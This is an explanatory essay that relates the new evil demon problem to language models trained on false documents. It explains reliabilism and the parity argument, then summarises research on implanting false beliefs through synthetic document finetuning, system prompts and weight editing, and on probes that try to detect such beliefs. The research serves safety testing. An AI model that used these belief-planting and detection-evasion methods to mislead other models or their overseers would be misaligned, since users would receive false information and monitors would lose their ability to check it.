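# The new evil demon problem and language models trained on false documents

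## The deceived duplicate and the argument against reliabilism

The new evil demon problem, from epistemology (the philosophical study of knowledge and belief), concerns a person whom a powerful agent deceives about nearly everything, but whose experiences, memories and reasoning exactly match those of a well-informed person. The deceived person knows almost nothing about her surroundings, but philosophers disagree about whether her beliefs are also less justified than the well-informed person's. The philosopher Stewart Cohen raised the problem in the early 1980s as an objection to reliabilism, a family of theories that tie a belief's justification to how often the way it was formed produces true beliefs.

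A similar question comes up for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because developers can train them on invented documents. Suppose a developer trains one copy of a model on a few thousand accurate news reports, all stating that a certain bridge reopened in May. She trains a second copy on the same number of invented reports, which are just as detailed and consistent with each other but all falsely state that the bridge reopened in September. When asked about the bridge, each model gives its date with the same confidence. Is anything wrong with the second model's belief besides its being false?

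Philosophers who debated the new evil demon problem had human beings in mind, so applying their arguments to language models is a further step. It helps to understand the human case first.

### Truth, justification and knowledge

A belief is justified when someone holds it as they ought to. Justification differs from truth, and a belief can have either one without the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* gives an example of each case. Someone who believes that the sky is blue because they read it in a horoscope has a true but unjustified belief. A physicist of the late 1700s who had followed Newton's arguments, and whose colleagues all vouched for them, plausibly had a justified belief in Newtonian physics, even though Einstein later showed that Newton was wrong. Most philosophers now accept that a justified belief can be false.

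Knowledge requires more than justified belief. On the traditional account, a person knows something when she believes it, it is true, and her belief is justified. These three conditions are not quite enough. A person who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time has a justified true belief about the time, but she is right by luck, and few would call that knowledge.

The second model's belief about when the bridge reopened is not knowledge, because the date is wrong. The belief might still be justified, like the Newtonian's, or unjustified, like the horoscope reader's, depending on what makes a belief justified.

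### Internalist and reliabilist theories

Internalism is the view that whether a belief is justified depends only on factors internal to the believer. Suppose two commuters glance at identical station clocks and both come to believe that it is ten past eight, but one of the clocks stopped the night before. If nothing in the commuters' minds differs (same glance, same memories of the clock being right), an internalist counts them as equally justified.

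Internalists disagree about which internal factors matter. Accessibilism is the view that the justifying factors must be available to the believer on reflection. A shopper who believes that the chemist shuts at six meets that condition if he can recall reading the hours on the door. Mentalism is the view that any two believers who are exactly alike mentally are alike in justification, whether or not they can bring the relevant mental states to mind. An experienced birdwatcher, for example, may recognise a warbler by its song because of memories she can no longer retrieve. A mentalist can count those memories in her favour, but an accessibilist has to find something she can bring to mind, perhaps just the way the song strikes her now.

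Process reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs. Alvin Goldman proposed it in 1979. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* lists distinct memory, attentive viewing and valid deduction as reliable processes, and guessing, wishful thinking and hasty generalisation as unreliable ones. Suppose Jones believes that there is an animal in her back yard. Her belief is justified if she holds it because she watched a blue jay land there, but not if she holds it only because a notorious liar told her, even if it is true. Goldman also allowed for defeaters, which are considerations that remove or weaken a belief's justification. On his formulation, a belief is not justified if the believer had another reliable process available that would have led her to drop the belief had she used it as well.

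Reliabilism is appealing partly because it explains what makes a belief justified. An account on which justified beliefs rest on "good reasons" or "solid evidence" still has to explain what makes reasons good or evidence solid. Goldman wanted an explanation that did not itself use evaluative words, and a process's ratio of true to false beliefs provides one. In *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, the philosopher Peter Graham describes the dispute in terms of two facts that both sides accept. People are justified in taking their perceptual experience at face value, as long as nothing counts against it, and doing so reliably leads to true beliefs. Reliabilists think the second fact helps explain the first, while internalists deny this.

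Everyday mistakes do little to decide between internalism and reliabilism. A commuter who trusts a stopped station clock is justified on both theories. The belief is justified on reliabilism because reading station clocks usually gives the right time, and one failure does not make the process unreliable. A case that separates the theories needs a believer whose belief-forming processes nearly always fail but whose mental life is unchanged.

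### The demon case

In *Justification, Truth, and Coherence*, Lehrer and Cohen (1983) ask the reader to imagine that a powerful demon or a malevolent scientist has made human perception, memory and inference unreliable without anyone noticing. People's experiences and reasoning are just what they would be if those processes were reliable. Reliabilism implies that the resulting beliefs are not justified. Lehrer and Cohen call this result unacceptable because people would be just as well justified if the demon story were true as if it were false.

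According to a note in the paper, Lehrer and Cohen were responsible for different parts, and the criticisms of reliabilism are Cohen's. He developed them the following year in *Justification and truth* (Cohen, 1984). There he argues that if people have every reason to think perception is reliable and no inkling that it isn't, the mere fact that it is unreliable should not affect its power to justify beliefs.

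In Graham's version of the case, Norma is an ordinary adult walking in a park and forming true beliefs about what she sees. Vicki, her psychological duplicate in another possible world, floats in a vat of nutrients while a supercomputer feeds her sensory systems exactly the perceptual representations that Norma has. Everything looks the same to Vicki as to Norma, she cannot detect the deception, and nearly all her beliefs about her surroundings are false. Graham prefers this version to one with a Cartesian disembodied spirit because he doubts that such spirits are possible and thinks the vat case clearly is.

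Norma sees that there is a duck on the pond, which she could not do unless there were one. Vicki only seems to see a duck. Philosophers call states of the first kind factive, because being in them requires the world to be a certain way, and states of the second kind non-factive. Norma also seems to see a duck, and the case depends on the duplicates sharing all their non-factive states.

In the seventeenth century, René Descartes used a demon to raise a sceptical problem, which each person has to pose about herself. Since a demon could produce all of my experiences, and I cannot rule that out by introspection, how can I claim to know anything about the external world? The new problem instead assumes that Norma perceives the park and knows a good deal about it, and that Vicki does not, and asks how their beliefs compare in justification. Even a philosopher who is not troubled by scepticism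 has to answer it.

Lehrer and Cohen explain why reliabilism might have seemed safe from Descartes's demon. The possibility of such a demon is a problem for anyone who thinks a justified belief has to be true, because it shows that the same justifying conditions could obtain while the belief is false. It doesn't threaten reliabilism, because it shows only that belief-forming processes could be unreliable, which is compatible with their being reliable in fact. The problem for reliabilism arises when we suppose that the demon story is true and ask what reliabilism implies about the demon's victims.

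The developer with the two bridge models is in the same position as the philosopher in the new evil demon problem, because she knows which reports were invented. She can ask how the second model's belief compares with the first's without requiring the second model to prove that its reports were genuine.

### The argument in three steps

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* sets out the argument against reliabilism roughly as follows:

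1. The deceived duplicate is no less justified in her beliefs than her undeceived twin.
2. The processes that produce the duplicate's beliefs are wholly unreliable.
3. So a belief can be justified even if the process that produced it is unreliable. Reliability is not necessary for justification.

Nearly all of the dispute is about the first step, the parity claim, but the conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that Norma *is* justified. Parity is only a comparison, so a sceptic could accept it on the grounds that neither Norma nor Vicki is justified in believing anything about the outside world. Littlejohn's *A Plea for Epistemic Excuses* splits the internalist's verdict into the two claims the argument needs. *Equality* is the claim that the beliefs in the good case and the bad case are equally justified, and *Sufficiency* is the claim that the beliefs in the bad case are in fact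 justified.

The second step, which looks like a plain description of the vat, is true if we measure reliability in the believer's own world. Graham's statement of simple reliabilism explicitly does so, assessing a belief in any possible world by whether the process behind it reliably produces true beliefs in that world. Some reliabilists reply by measuring reliability elsewhere, while others still measure it in the believer's world but reject parity.

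The conclusion leaves open whether reliability is enough for justification, and it does not rule out every other link between justification and truth. Some philosophers have drawn stronger conclusions from the demon case. John Pollock and Joseph Cruz, whom Graham quotes, concluded that reliability has nothing to do with justification. According to the encyclopedia's entry, Ralph Wedgwood took the case to show that if two believers are in the same non-factive mental states, their beliefs are always equally justified. This view, mentalism, rules out any theory that makes justification depend on the outside world. Lehrer and Cohen kept a connection with reliability. On their view, a belief is justified only if it is probable, given everything else the person accepts, that she is reliable about such matters. Vicki's belief meets this condition because, given all that she accepts, it is very improbable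 that a supercomputer is feeding her the experience of a park.

### What supports the parity claim

Most of the support is intuition. People see that Vicki reasons just as Norma does from the same experiences, and they think it wrong to judge her beliefs less justified. The encyclopedia's entry reports that most epistemologists who have discussed the case share this reaction, though it names several who deny that the victims' beliefs are justified, including Kent Bach, Bill Brewer, Mylan Engel and Jonathan Sutton. Even Lehrer and Cohen, who defend the intuition, grant that there is some reason to say that a deceived person is less well justified than she thinks. They also allow for a second kind of justification that she would lack, one that depends on her assumptions being correct. The intuition is still evidence despite these qualifications, but it would be better to have further support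 for it.

Cohen argued that justification is a normative notion, one we use to assess how well somebody has done. In the joint paper it is "an evaluation of how well one has pursued one's epistemic goals". In his own paper he says of a believer whose belief fits the available evidence that "he is not to be held responsible for circumstances beyond his ken". Vicki has pursued the truth as well as Norma has. They differ because of a computer that Vicki has no way of finding out about, and it seems unfair to count this against her.

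Others have made similar arguments. If justification consists in doing one's duty as a believer, it is hard to say which duty Vicki has neglected. If a justified belief is a rationally held one, as Harold Langsam suggests, then anyone who denies that Vicki is justified has to call her irrational for believing that she has hands. They ought then to explain where her reasoning goes wrong, given that it matches Norma's at every step.

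Critics accept that justification is normative but deny that parity follows, because many normative notions depend on facts that a person could not have known. Suppose a nurse gives a patient the drug named on the label, but the manufacturer has mislabelled the bottle and the patient is harmed. Giving that drug was the wrong thing to do, but the nurse has an excuse and nobody should blame her. Littlejohn takes this distinction between justification and excuse from J. L. Austin. Justifying an action means showing that there was sufficient reason for it, while excusing it means conceding that there was not and arguing that blame would still be out of place. Littlejohn says that he too reacts favourably to the demon's victim. But he thinks people would react the same way if she had a good excuse and no justification, so we cannot infer from the reaction which she has.

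This seems right about Cohen's remark on responsibility, which shows that Vicki is not to blame. Whether it follows that she is justified is the point in dispute. But defenders of parity, as Graham describes their view, also hold that taking experience at face value, with no reason for suspicion, is the correct response to the experiences Vicki has. They think she did the right thing and got a bad result, unlike the nurse, who blamelessly did the wrong thing. Whether that is the better description depends on whether one thinks believers are supposed to respond properly to what they have to go on or to arrive at the truth, and the demon case alone does not settle that.

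### Language models, and the assumption that they have beliefs

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a language model as an artificial neural network, which is made of layers of simple, connected computing units. Each connection has a numerical *weight*, and the weights and wiring together determine the network's output for a given input.

Developers set the network's weights by training it. In *pretraining*, the network predicts each next word or piece of a word in a *corpus*, a body of text that can run to trillions of words. An algorithm slightly adjusts the weights after each attempt to improve the predictions. The resulting network continues text plausibly but is not much use in conversation. Developers turn it into a chatbot by *fine-tuning*, which changes the same weights through further training on a smaller, chosen set of material. They can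 also use fine-tuning to instil a particular claim. In synthetic document finetuning, for example, they train the network on machine-written documents that all presuppose the claim.

In ordinary use the weights stay fixed. When a user types a question, the network computes new intermediate values, called *activations*, from the weights and the input text. The *context window* is the text the model can take as input at one time: the question, any documents the user has pasted in, and the answer so far.

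A false report can therefore affect a model in two ways. If a developer trains the model on it, it changes the weights. If a user puts it in the context window, it affects the activations while it is there but doesn't change the weights. The bridge models were trained on their reports, so when someone later asks about the bridge, the reports are no longer in the input and only their effect on the weights remains. Because the two models learned from different reports, their weights differ, so they are very similar but not exact internal duplicates as Norma and Vicki are.

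This matters for justification only if models have beliefs. I assume here that they do, at least in the modest sense of having stable dispositions to assert claims and act on them. The second bridge model believes that the bridge reopened in September if it gives that date however the user phrases the question, and relies on that date when someone asks for a delivery route in July. Belief in this sense does not require consciousness, and experiments can test whether the dispositions are stable. Millière and Buckner report that some philosophers doubt whether models have stable belief-like states, because a model's answers can change with the wording of the prompt.

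The main reason to doubt that language models have beliefs concerns how they are trained. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that a false belief is defective. Someone who falsely believes that she is head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who merely imagines it has not. Pretraining, however, corrects a model's internal states only for failing to predict the text. A state that predicts invented text well is not defective by that standard, so it is hard to see how it could be a belief. Their answer is that developers often go on to fine-tune a model on human ratings that reward truthful responses, and that this can make truth part of what its internal states are for. That answer helps more with chatbots than with models trained only to continue text. Verdicts about whether a model's beliefs are justified,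 for the bridge pair or any other, are therefore conditional on its having beliefs. If the second model has none, its September date is still wrong, but it has no belief that could be justified or unjustified.

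## How false beliefs are implanted and how closely they resemble ordinary ones

The bridge models are made up, but researchers do deliberately train models on false documents, mostly for safety purposes. One use is to replace a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject with plausible errors. Another is to test for harmful aims by giving a model a false belief that would lead it to act in a recognisable way if it had such aims. Neither works if the model repeats the false claim when asked about it but otherwise ignores it. Researchers have therefore tested how closely implanted beliefs resemble what a model learned in the ordinary way. An *implanted belief* is a claim that a model treats as true because developers trained or edited it to do so.

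The same tests help show whether a fine-tuned model resembles Vicki, whose false beliefs about the park guide her reasoning just as Norma's true ones do. If the model only repeats its false claim without reasoning from it, it isn't much like Vicki, and there is little point in asking whether it is as justified as a model trained on the truth.

### Synthetic document finetuning

The method that has worked best is synthetic document finetuning (SDF). Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, describe a procedure for it that builds on earlier safety research. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. To implant the false date for the bridge, a developer would go through these steps:

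1. She writes a *universe context*, a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. It would state that the bridge reopened in September, and might add why the repairs overran and how the town coped over the summer.
2. She draws a list of key facts from the description.
3. For each key fact, a language model thinks up types of document that might mention it, such as news articles or textbooks. It then sketches specific documents of each type and writes them.
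4. A language model criticises and revises each document to make it more realistic and more consistent with the universe context.
5. The developer trains the target model on the finished documents as though they were extra pretraining text.

The universe context is long because a bare claim leaves too many details open. For example, if the claim is only that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, one document might state that a year on Earth is still the same length and another that it isn't. Writing all the documents from a shared description prevents such contradictions.

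The model learns to predict text whose writers take the September date for granted, and afterwards it gives that date in conversation too, even though none of the documents contains instructions about what to say to users.

Wang and colleagues tried this on several models, mainly Claude 3.5 Haiku, and usually with 40,000 documents. They count a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in a wide range of contexts, which is close to the modest sense of belief assumed for the bridge models. By that standard, SDF worked for all but the most implausible claims. In their strictest test, they showed the model full descriptions of the true and false versions and asked which was more likely to be true. The more a claim conflicted with what the model already knew, the less often it chose the false version.

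They also reported at first that the revision step greatly strengthened the beliefs, but two months later they found a bug. The model writing the first drafts had never received the universe context, so the drafts sometimes contradicted it, and revision had been correcting those contradictions. With the bug fixed, revision helps only modestly.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, changed the method and tested the results much more thoroughly. They generated 40,000 documents for each claim, or about 20 million *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages because, without them, a fine-tuned model tends to bring up its new belief where it doesn't belong. For example, a model trained to believe that the drug Relyvrio had won unanimous approval after strong trials mentioned the drug to someone who asked about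 careers in healthcare policy. Slocum and colleagues also put a short tag at the start of every synthetic document and did not train the model to predict the tag. The model still learns the claim, but it learns to raise the subject unprompted mainly when it sees the tag.

### Prompting and direct weight editing

Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with two other ways of changing what a model treats as true. The simplest is to state the claim in the *system prompt*, the text a developer places before a conversation. They had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim and kept the most effective one. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights.

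The other method, mechanistic editing, changes the weights without any documents. It locates the part of the network that links a subject to an attribute and overwrites the link, so a model that used to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" now answers "Rome". Slocum and colleagues used a leading version called AlphaEdit. It handles single associations, so they had to break each universe context into one-sentence claims, and many of these did not fit the format. A sentence like "the amendment passed by 52 to 48 per cent" is short enough to edit in, but it doesn't identify the amendment. Adding that detail makes the representation of the subject, which the edit targets, less distinct. The method's poor results below may therefore be due as much to the complexity of the claims as to editing in general.

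The main experiments implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chatbot from Meta with 70 billion weights. The claims fell into four classes of plausibility.

| Class | Relation to what the model already knows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Nothing in the original training data contradicts it | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
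| Before the knowledge cutoff | Contradicts reports of a particular event, but is quite conceivable | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Subtle | Sounds plausible but conflicts with technical knowledge | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | Conflicts with basic science or history | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

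A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date its original training data ends. For each claim, the researchers measured *belief depth*, meaning how far the claim generalises, how well it withstands challenge, and how closely the model's internal representation of it resembles that of ordinary knowledge.

### Whether models use what they have learned

Someone who believes that cakes bake at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F, will set her oven to 450°F as well as give that figure in a quiz. Slocum and colleagues used three kinds of test to check whether a model trained on a false claim would apply it this broadly. They gave the model practical tasks where the claim was relevant, such as writing code for a smart oven. They asked about the claim's consequences without mentioning the claim itself, for instance what safety rules a commercial bakery needs. They also asked for rough numerical estimates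 that depend on the claim only indirectly, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly its ovens wear out. Another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, classified each answer by whether it fitted the false claim or the true one better, and the researchers excluded answers it classified as ambiguous.

Both SDF and prompting passed these tests on most claims, though less reliably on egregious ones, and mechanistic editing mostly failed. One of the false claims was that financial traders unconsciously place orders at prices related by Fibonacci ratios, as a fictional Dr Elena Marconi had supposedly shown in 2018. When the researchers asked the SDF model to improve a trading algorithm, it built the supposed effect into its code and cited Marconi's research. SDF models also gave the false answers when asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean, although all the training documents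 were in English.

The scores for events after the knowledge cutoff overstate the effect of the false documents. Slocum and colleagues chose newsworthy events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and the false version was usually that the event had not happened. The model often treated that version as more plausible than the truth even before it was trained on the documents.

Some evidence suggests that SDF also generalises less well on contested topics. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* used synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The models' sentiment changed on direct questions about those topics, but not on loosely related ones, and their behaviour on practical tasks stayed the same. Training on conversations that voiced liberal or conservative opinions did affect a practical task. A possible explanation is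 that a false oven temperature determines what the code for an oven should contain, whereas facts about factory farming leave open what anyone should do about it. These results suggest limits on how widely SDF influences a model's attitudes, but they don't cast much doubt on the oven case.

### Whether the beliefs withstand challenge

So far prompting looks about as good as SDF, but the two differ when someone gives the model a reason to doubt the claim.

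In August 2022, voters in Kansas rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim that the amendment had passed by 52 to 48 per cent, using SDF for one model and a system prompt for another. Both models told users that it had passed. The researchers then told each model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". The prompted model replied that voters had defeated the amendment, while the SDF model replied that, according to verified information, the amendment had passed.

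Across the 24 claims, the instruction lowered the rate of false answers only slightly for SDF models but a great deal for prompted models. In another test, the researchers showed the model a passage that asserted the implanted claim and asked it to find the error. In the Kansas case, the SDF model quibbled about a detail of the resulting abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed. Finally, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against each implanted claim over four turns, pointing out contradictions. Prompted models often gave in. SDF models mostly held on to all but the egregious claims, and often tried to persuade Claude with details from the universe context.

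To test whether the SDF models were only pretending to believe the false claim, Slocum and colleagues told an unmodified Llama model to pretend that it was true. This model gave the false answer to ordinary questions about as readily as an SDF model did, but much less often when it was also told to scrutinise its reasoning. When they described situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm, the pretending model often reverted to the truth, while the SDF models kept giving the false answer for subtle claims and for events before the cutoff. This is good evidence that the SDF models were not pretending, because a model trained to avoid harm would tend to drop the pretence when the stakes are high.

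Longer reasoning didn't dislodge the claims either. The researchers implanted six of them in Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model that can reason in writing before it answers. They tried asking for up to 30 steps of thought, asking for increasingly rigorous analysis, telling the model to think aloud for up to a working day, and forcing it to use a fixed number of tokens. Each time, they also told it to consider whether its knowledge was reliable. None of the four methods consistently reduced the false answers. In one transcript, the model noted that baking at 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F. The model switched positions partway through its reasoning at most a tenth of the time.

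The test stops at about 1,200 tokens, beyond which the model only repeated itself. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current training gives reasoning models little practice in questioning their firm beliefs. If so, the result reflects how current models use their thinking time, and a model trained to check its own beliefs might do better.

Outside evidence had much more effect than argument. The SDF models gave the false answer far less often when they appeared to run a web search that returned a detailed account of the true facts. But the original model was just as easy to move in the other direction. It tended to accept a false claim when search results supported it, despite having learned the truth in pretraining. So when SDF models change their answers after a search, the change may only reflect a general tendency to accept search results.

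The egregious claims resembled ordinary beliefs least. The gravity model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers showed it a passage stating the law and asked what was wrong, it identified the law as false. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that Haiku similarly applied the cubic law to a physics problem but recognised the true law when shown the two descriptions side by side.

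It is hard to say what the gravity model believes. It may believe the inverse cube law but sometimes abandon it, or it may still believe the inverse square law but use the inverse cube law when nothing prompts it to check. Neither description quite fits the modest definition of belief, because the model's disposition varies with the question. Most of the more plausible implanted claims do not raise this problem.

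### What probes find inside the models

All these tests rely on what models write. A model could in principle learn to act as if a claim were true while its activations still represented the claim as false, so researchers also look at the activations.

They do this with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a property such as truth. The researchers feed the model statements whose truth value they know and record the activations at some layer as a list of numbers, **a**. They then look for a list of weights **w** and a constant *b* such that

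p = σ(**w** · **a** + *b*)

is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Since the formula only weights the activations and adds them up, a probe of this kind works if true and false statements differ along a consistent direction in the space of activations.

Slocum and colleagues trained standard probes on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions unrelated to the implanted claims. They then applied the probes to the implanted claims and their true counterparts, and counted an implant as successful only if the probe misclassified both. In the Kansas case, the probe had to classify "the amendment passed" as true and "the amendment failed" as false. The probes misclassified both statements for most claims outside the egregious class.

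This finding is weaker than it looks, because the probes gave much the same results for prompted models, which gave up their claims as soon as anyone challenged them. A standard probe may therefore detect which claim a model is currently using, even if the model would readily drop it.

The second study used a harder test. As Slocum and colleagues explain, an *adversarial* probe has implanted claims among its training examples, labelled as true or false according to the real facts. The probe can therefore learn any consistent difference between false implants and truths, even one unrelated to how a model normally represents truth. The researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics with no implanted claims. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out.

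These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but they missed every false event set after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five set before it. For those claims, the method found no direction that separated the implanted falsehoods from what the model had learned normally.

This study is the closest in the literature to the bridge example because it implanted true claims as well as false ones. The same procedure implanted both, and they differed in whether the documents were right. However, the study put both kinds of claim in one model, whereas the bridge example puts the two dates in separate models. When the false claim was plausible enough, the probe could not distinguish it from a true one. The probe used only a weighted sum, so a more complicated classifier might still find a difference.

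The probes' success in catching some false claims does not show that the model disbelieved them. As Slocum and colleagues write, "distinguishability does not necessarily imply disbelief". A false claim might leave a distinctive trace because of the wording of its documents. They included the true implants partly to guard against this, since a probe that only recognised synthetic text would misclassify them. When they removed the true implants from the probe's training examples, it caught more of the false events dated before the cutoff, which suggests that it was then relying partly on signs of synthetic training.

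They also broke one adversarial probe down into the features it relied on. Some of these respond to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent certain implants a little like suppositions. Others respond to how normal a text seems, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. This emphasis on surprise also exposed the implanted beliefs in conversation, since the models often named them when asked whether they held any surprising beliefs. This needn't mean that the models doubted them, because a person can sincerely hold a belief and know that others find it surprising.

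### Implanting a claim through the prompt

SDF needs a separate round of training for each set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that would believe whatever its developers put in a marked slot in the system prompt. They placed a false claim in the slot, followed it with a document that presupposed the claim, and trained the model to predict the document. After repeating this for many claims, they put new claims in the slot and checked whether the model treated them as its own knowledge.

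The main measure is the *belief rate*, the share of responses that act on the claim without mentioning the slot or the prompt, either in the answer or in the model's written reasoning. A response that begins "the provided facts state that" counts as a failure. On simple questions, the belief rate for new claims was 0.09 in the original model, Qwen3-8B. It rose to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and to 0.86 after 10,000. But these new claims came from the same generator as the training claims. On claims from two public collections, the rate was lower, at about 0.16 after 100 training claims and 0.6 after 4,000.

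The resulting models came close to ordinary SDF models on questions about consequences and on rough estimates. They did worse on practical tasks, where they more often cited the prompt, and worse still in the push-back test, in which a user asks whether the model is sure and then tells it that authoritative references say the opposite. The new method beat plain prompting on this test, but ordinary SDF models stuck to the false claim more often. In a separate run of the test on 80 claims, the model trained with the new method was still asserting the false claim at the end of 47 per cent of conversations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the original model.

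Sutradhar and Roger also tried rewarding the model for acting on the claim without mentioning where it came from. This raised the belief rate further, but the reward was nearly the same as the measure of belief. As they point out, the model might have learned not to mention the prompt without believing the claim any more than before. Before any such reward, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the claims about 90 per cent of the time, but did so without citing the prompt at most 20 per cent of the time. It could therefore score much higher just by no longer citing the prompt.

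A *Jacobian lens* provided a measure that didn't depend on the model's answers. The lens translates activations in a middle layer into the words they make the model more likely to produce. The measure was how many of the top ten words at each position were terms such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. Just after reading a false claim, the original model averaged 0.534 such words, compared with 0.007 for a true claim. The model trained with the new method averaged 0.013 for false claims and 0.010 for true ones. An ordinary SDF model could still register falsehoods in general, averaging 0.324 for claims implanted in other models, but not the claim it had learned, for which it averaged 0.006.

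The evidence is less clear for the new method. Its training also reduced the count for false statements in the system prompt outside the slot, from 1.74 in the original model to about a fifth of that. The low count inside the slot may therefore partly reflect a general loss of sensitivity to falsehoods in the prompt. The count also did not predict which claims this model would abandon under push-back. If a low count meant firm belief, one would expect the claims with the lowest counts to survive best.

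### Effects on the model's other beliefs

Implanting a single false belief in a model might also disturb its other beliefs about the world. To check, Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional. Half were real, such as the mineral olivine, and half were invented counterparts that appear in no training data, such as a mineral called orrenite. They subtracted the average probability of "real" for the invented things from the average for the real ones, so a perfect score is 1.

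The original model scored 0.938. Models that had each learned one false claim through ordinary SDF averaged 0.620, while the model trained through the prompt scored 0.842. The SDF models' scores fell because they gave invented things a 34 per cent chance of being real, up from under 1 per cent. Their confidence that real things were real did not fall, and they still identified famous fictions such as Hogwarts almost as well as before. SDF documents describe made-up people, institutions and discoveries in a confident tone, which may teach the models that an unfamiliar name probably belongs to something real.

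Smaller experiments on Llama 3 models, with three billion and eight billion weights, used probes to track how implanting false claims affected related beliefs. The experimenters implanted three claims: bad advice on baking cakes, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and the idea that the result of a calculation depends on where it is done. For each claim, they wrote 20 statements that would be more likely if it were true. For instance, if astronomers had found a new dwarf planet, schools would probably have updated their science lessons.

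In the smaller model, all three implants raised the average probability of related statements. The probability of the baking claim rose by 0.53, and the average for statements related to it rose by 0.27. In the larger model, the probability of the baking claim rose by 0.38 but the average for related statements did not change. Only the claim about calculations clearly raised the probability of related statements in that model. The smaller model's answers on unrelated matters also changed when they should not have, so some of its apparent inferences may have been a general disturbance. Each group had only 20 statements, too few to conclude much from the difference between the models.

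The same experiments measured how well the probes separated plain truths from plain falsehoods, such as the claim that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*. In the larger model, the gap between the two groups' average probabilities shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78 after SDF. Training on two sets of ordinary conversations left the gap unchanged. But training on mathematical reasoning reduced it to 0.75, so false content can't be the only cause, and a shift to unusual material may be enough to narrow the gap.

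## When two models are internal duplicates

The question of whether a model trained on lies is as justified as one trained on truths can mean two things. It might be about the same documents producing the same model in two possible worlds but being accurate in only one. Or it might be about two models in our world that a developer trains on opposite claims, like the May and September bridge models. The difference matters because the argument against reliabilism is about believers who are exactly alike inside, and the bridge models are not.

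*The Externalist's Demon* (Littlejohn, 2009) defines two believers as *epistemic counterparts* if they are in exactly the same non-factive mental states. Parity is the claim that one counterpart is justified in believing a proposition *p* if and only if the other is. In the paper's example, Audrey strikes a match and lights her stove, while a demon makes it seem to Cooper that he is doing the same. Both believe that the stove is lit. The bridge models believe different things, so this form of parity doesn't apply to them.

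### What fixes a model's weights

The result of fine-tuning can be written as

W = T(W₀, D, s)

W₀ is the model's weights before fine-tuning, and D is the set of documents. The *random seed*, s, is a number that determines every random choice in the run, such as the order of the documents. The training procedure, T, turns these inputs into the final weights, W.

The procedure works in small steps. Slocum and colleagues typically trained on eight documents at a time, so one pass through 40,000 documents took 5,000 steps. In the simplest version of such a procedure, each step follows the rule

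Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η g(Wₜ, Bₜ)

where Wₜ is the current set of weights and Bₜ is the next batch of documents. The function g gives the direction in which changing the weights would most increase the model's prediction errors on that batch. The rule moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction, and the small number η sets how far.

If two runs start from the same weights and use the same batches in the same order, their weights agree after every step. In practice, processors that add many numbers in parallel can round them slightly differently from one run to the next, so the same seed does not always reproduce the same weights. For a thought experiment, we can count the rounding as part of T.

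The formula has no term for whether the documents are true. The facts can affect W only by affecting which documents end up in D. If the bridge had really reopened in September, and reporters had written word for word what the developer's software generated, training would have produced exactly the same model.

The two models would also match throughout their training. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the demon's victim as someone who has been in the same non-factive states as her counterpart since birth. The nearest equivalent for a model is two training runs that match at every step.

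A developer can't build two duplicates in the same world that differ in whether they are right about when the bridge reopened. Every copy of the weights will give September as the date, so the copies will all be right or all be wrong. For one to be right and the other wrong, they have to be in different possible worlds, as Norma and Vicki are.

### The BRICS model and its twin

Silins says in *The Evil Demon Inside* that demon cases usually hold a believer's internal mental states fixed and vary how those states relate to whatever the beliefs are about. Silins is writing about people, but the same method can be tried on a model.

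A good claim to try it on is that Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a bloc of emerging economies, in January 2025. Slocum and colleagues use this to illustrate false claims about events after a model's knowledge cutoff, though it is not among the 24 claims in their main experiments. Suppose a developer implants it by their method, with 40,000 invented documents. Now imagine a twin of her model in a world where Indonesia did withdraw and the documents are accurate. For the twin to be an internal duplicate, four things have to be the same in both worlds:

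1. The starting weights, and therefore the original training data. This is easy to arrange, because the two worlds can have the same history until January 2025, and the original data ends before then. That data is equally accurate in both.
2. The fine-tuning documents, word for word, including any ordinary web pages mixed in with them.
3. The seed and the training procedure.
4. The text the model is responding to when someone asks about Indonesia.

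The worlds differ in what Indonesia did and in where the documents came from.

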